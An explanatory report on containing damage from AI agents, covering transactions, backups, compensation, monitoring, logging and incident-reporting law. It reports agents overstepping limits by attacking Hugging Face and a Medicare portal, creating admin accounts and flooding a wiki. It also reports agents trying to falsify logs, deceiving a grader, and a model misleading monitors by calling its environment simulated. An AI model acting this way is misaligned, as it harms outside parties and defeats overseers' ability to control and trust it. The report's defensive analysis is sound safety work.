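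A *transaction* is a group of database changes that take effect together or not at all. Until the program commits the changes, it can cancel them all, which is called rolling back. An agent could update 1,000 customer records inside a transaction, count the changed rows, and roll back if the number is wrong. This check is useful only if ordinary code performs it or the agent reliably does.

Rolling back a transaction usually undoes only changes inside the database. Suppose the shop's program marks an order as refunded, sends the refund request to Stripe, and then hits an error and rolls back. The order appears unrefunded, but the customer still gets the money, and the next attempt may pay them again. A safer program first saves a record of the intended refund with a unique identifier, then sends the same identifier with every attempt. A payment service that supports such identifiers can then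 detect a retry and avoid paying twice.

### Undoing and compensating

After a change takes effect, the shop may still be able to restore the earlier state. Delayed deletion, such as Railway's, helps only if the delay applies to every route the agent can use to delete data and the agent cannot use its credential to erase the data before the delay ends.

Backups cover longer periods and more kinds of damage. The agent's credential should not allow it to delete or overwrite them, which in practice means keeping them in a separate account. The program that makes them needs permission to add new copies but not to remove old ones. Someone also has to practice restoring them, since an untested backup may be incomplete.

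Restoring a database does not reverse what happened outside it. If the shop goes back to last night's copy, today's refunds disappear from its records but not from the customers' accounts. An agent that worked from the restored records could issue all of those refunds again. The shop has to compare its records with Stripe's before an agent uses them.

Some actions cannot be undone. The shop can only *compensate* for them, which means taking a new action to reduce the harm.

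| Action | Can the shop undo it? | How can it compensate? | What may remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting an order record | Yes, during the delay or from a backup | Usually no need | Work lost in the meantime |
| Refunding $400 instead of $40 | Only briefly, if at all | Ask the customer to return $360 | The money, if the customer refuses |
| Emailing a customer's details to a stranger | No | Ask the stranger to delete them, and tell the customer | The stranger's knowledge |
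| Exposing a secret key | No | Cancel the key and issue a new one | Anything someone did or copied with it |

Compensation can also go wrong. An agent trying to recover $360 might charge the wrong customer, so the shop should apply the same limits to corrections as to the original payments.

The shop can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it. If the refund service holds each refund for an hour before calling Stripe, an employee can cancel a wrong one with no effect on the customer. Card refunds take days to arrive anyway, so few customers would notice the extra hour. The shop could delay emails in the same way. But a delay prevents a loss only if someone spots the mistake in time, so an hour doesn't help with refunds that nobody looks at until the next morning.

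## Monitoring and response

While the shop holds a refund for an hour, a monitor can catch a mistake that every permission check allowed. Whether the monitor prevents the loss depends on what it reads, when it reads it, and who can stop the agent.

### What a monitor reads, and when

A monitor can read an agent's actions, its network traffic or its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. The traffic and tool call for the $400 refund would look normal to a monitor that doesn't have the agreed amount, but the reasoning might contain the mistake, such as a line converting $40 into 40000 cents.

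Written reasoning can also reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope", according to OpenAI. But models don't write down everything that influences them, so a monitor should check their actions as well.

A monitor that reads a tool call before it runs can block the call, as the approval classifiers in Claude Code and Codex do. After its July incidents, Anthropic built a similar classifier for its test environments. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person. A monitor that follows the run without holding calls can only raise an alarm, and somebody then has to stop the run. A review of stored transcripts comes too late to stop anything, but a company can use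 it to find out whom to warn. Before the incidents, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout a run, and to give the monitor the limits of the exercise. Without that information, a monitor in a hacking test can't distinguish a permitted attack on a practice machine from an attack on a stranger's machine.

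### Delay and the speed of harm

An alarm can prevent only the harm that would have come after the agent stops:

time to stop = time to notice + time to decide + time to shut down

Suppose the shop's monitor pages an employee, who stops the agent within 30 minutes. An agent that gets 2% of 1,000 monthly refunds wrong makes a mistake about every day and a half, so the employee will usually stop it before the second one. But a script that refunds 1,000 orders at five per second finishes in 200 seconds, and the shop loses $400,000 before the employee has read the message.

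The delays in 2026 varied just as widely:

| Case | Duration of the harmful activity | When the agent's operator noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PocketOS deletion** | 9 seconds | After it had finished | Nothing was left to stop |
| **AISI's tests** | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | AISI ended all runs within an hour of the alert |
| **OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face** | 11 to 13 July | 19 July, through an alert about other activity | Staff began stopping runs after five and a half hours |
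| **Medicare portal** | One morning, 19 June | By 12 August, up to 54 days later | OpenAI notified the agency 29 days after that |

AISI responded quickly once it had an alert, but by then the agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic.

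Stopping the runs within 30 minutes of the first disclosure in the Hugging Face attack would have been too late to keep credentials off the agents' message board, but could have prevented much of the rest, including the commands the agents ran on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI records that an agent first obtained internal settings from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Working credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later. The agents did not run their first command on a Hugging Face server until 16:07, about eleven hours after that.

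The alert that finally led OpenAI to act came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned OpenAI's own research network. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 entries in a store of secrets, took over an underlying server and created an administrator account.

OpenAI had received a useful warning two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. On 27 June a security tool flagged a *port sweep*, in which a program tries many network connections to find open services. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the internal software service as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, so a faster alarm alone would not have solved the problem.

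### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent in the Medicare case to research public spending on medicine, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Nobody had asked it to attack anything. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public product.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website belonging to the government agency Services Australia.

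OpenAI later told the agency that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way back in.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach about three months after it happened and nine days after the email.

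In *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, Kobie (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to notify the government and called its way of doing so unacceptable. The official inquiry by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, agreed that the timing and method were inadequate. It also criticizes the government's own procedures, which officials had designed for malicious attacks and which did not help them recognize this kind of incident. Up to 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI knew about the breach, and only better monitoring could have shortened that period. Faster notification could have saved the other 29 days.

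Some security researchers doubt that the agent hacked the portal. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the website's code and found that it sent visitors to a guest address that required no login. The files the agent supposedly wrote could have been images that the portal created for every chart. This harmless explanation is less likely because OpenAI's email describes a deliberate test file and instructions to the server, and the agency's testers confirmed a vulnerability. The agent may still have got in through the guest address. Its activity logs could show what happened, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released them when Martin wrote in late September.

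The case is evidence that agents can attack outside systems even when no test tells them to hack something. Martin also reports that Transluce found agents linked to OpenAI using real attack techniques on other data sites in May and June while doing mundane research tasks. However, the Medicare agent was missing safeguards, so it is a poor guide to how often a public product would do the same.

### The wiki that OpenAI did not disclose

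OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, but did not announce that its agents had taken over DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The activity went back to mid-May. The researchers, led by a group called the Nightingale Collective, rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September.

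OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. According to Fortune (2026), it did so only after a Reuters report in which unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which doesn't answer the allegation about executives.

OpenAI said it considered the wiki similar to examples of misaligned behavior it had already published; its full explanation appears in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It said it had treated such behavior as a research question in the past, and it promised a framework for reporting future incidents. A published example of similar behavior may be enough for researchers, but a wiki's owner can't learn from it where thousands of strange posts came from.

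*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents, apparently OpenAI's, that collected access keys other people had left exposed online and used them to query an FBI site for public crime statistics. Agents also made almost 30 edits to a chemistry teacher's wiki, leaving links to help one another. These agents had permission to use the web, so a monitor that checked only for sandbox escapes would have missed all of this.

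Outsiders found these cases because the agents had left public traces. The same method would probably miss an agent that only read files on a private server.

### What a useful log records

The wiki's history recorded each change, which was enough to reconstruct the posts but not to establish who had set the agents their tasks. A log of an agent's actions should connect each change to the authority behind it. For the mistaken refund, it might contain:

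| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who authorized the action? | An employee approved a $40 refund on this ticket |
| Which credential did the agent use? | Refund token number 8113, issued for this order |
| What did the agent request? | A refund of 40000 cents |
| What did the check decide? | Allowed, because no rule compared the amounts |
| What changed? | The total refunded on the order rose from $0 to $400 |

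The first and last entries show the $360 error, and the fourth shows which rule the shop should add. A log that recorded only the request would look normal.

The credential entry is useful only if each run has its own credential. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for its software service, so the credential alone could not identify the run that used it. Responders removed the shared credential from new workloads in July.

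The log should record the token's number, not the token itself. Nolan reports that agents requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, and that their requests put somebody's access key on a public statistics page.

An agent should also have no way to edit the log. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to falsify their records, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The harness and the receiving service can each keep a record outside the agent's reach, so investigators can compare the two.

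### Tests made with hindsight

OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in the evaluations that led to the attack. It later tested its monitors on that activity and concluded that the system it now uses would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, Codex's auto-review system would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined.

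Anthropic ran similar tests on its own incidents. Its new live monitors, which block actions, reliably caught the behavior. The cybersecurity classifiers that ship with Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents Anthropic studied in depth, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two. A set of offline monitors that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated.

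These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well the monitors would detect the next incident. OpenAI says it used its findings from the investigation to improve its monitors' *recall*, the share of bad behavior they flag, for the kinds of behavior that had occurred, so success on the same incident is weak evidence about a different one. Anthropic's three cases are also too few to estimate a detection rate precisely.

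Neither company reports how often these monitors raise false alarms on ordinary runs. Suppose a company has 100,000 runs a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000. Staff would get 100 false alarms a day, and at 30 minutes each, investigating them would take 50 hours. To reduce this work, staff might make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then catch less than it did in the test.

A replay also can't measure how people would respond. OpenAI's estimate ends when the security team is paged, but on 27 June staff investigated a real alert and let the run continue. A better test would freeze the monitor's settings first, mix unfamiliar incidents with ordinary runs, and measure the time until the agent stops.

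### Rules for stopping a run

OpenAI's new rules address the decision that went wrong in June. When a monitor flags worrying activity, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If responders can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Stopping the activity could therefore take about an hour even when everyone follows the rules.

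The rules also change the default when staff are unsure. In June the run continued because nobody judged that it had to stop. Now a run with a severe alert should pause unless someone can show the alert is false. OpenAI is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is building tools to end evaluations when nobody answers a page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

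OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is given tools during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or evaluation. For its more capable Astra models, the requirement covers every use with tools. The requirement would have covered the ExploitGym runs.

An hour is still far too long for a deletion that takes seconds. Stopping the agent may also leave some of its access in place. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. If the shop stops its support agent, it should also cancel the agent's tokens and any refunds still in the queue.

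### Which incidents companies must report

California and New York have set deadlines for reporting a "critical safety incident" involving an advanced AI model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours once it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The deadlines apply to few of the agent incidents of 2026, because SB 53 defines "incident" narrowly. The definition covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, or by tampering with or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring is also covered, but only if this happens outside a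 test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a procedure for reporting critical safety incidents. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework defines systemic risk by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

The Medicare breach, the wiki posts and the PocketOS deletion all fall well short of these thresholds. The attack on Hugging Face comes closest, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls and tried to deceive a grader in a test that was not about deception. Someone would still have to decide whether this demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York's deadline is much shorter, but its law would not cover many more of these cases if the state interprets the term as California does.

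Even a law that covered the Medicare breach would not have shortened the longest delay, which came before discovery, because California's deadline runs from the discovery of an incident. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, a 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August and a 72-hour limit by 15 August. The actual notice came on 10 September. The state laws also require reports to state authorities, who would then have had to pass the warning to Services Australia.

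European rules leave a similar gap. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for AI developers, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. But the wiki incident does not clearly fit either category, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out.

Australia is planning broader rules. PM&C recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behavior and of cyber incidents caused by agents. In November the government said it would require companies to report AI breaches and would create a regulator, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The government also plans "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare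 breach* (2026). It intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. If the law follows PM&C's wording, it would cover the Medicare breach and probably also the wiki case, in which the agents did not injure anyone or break through a security barrier.
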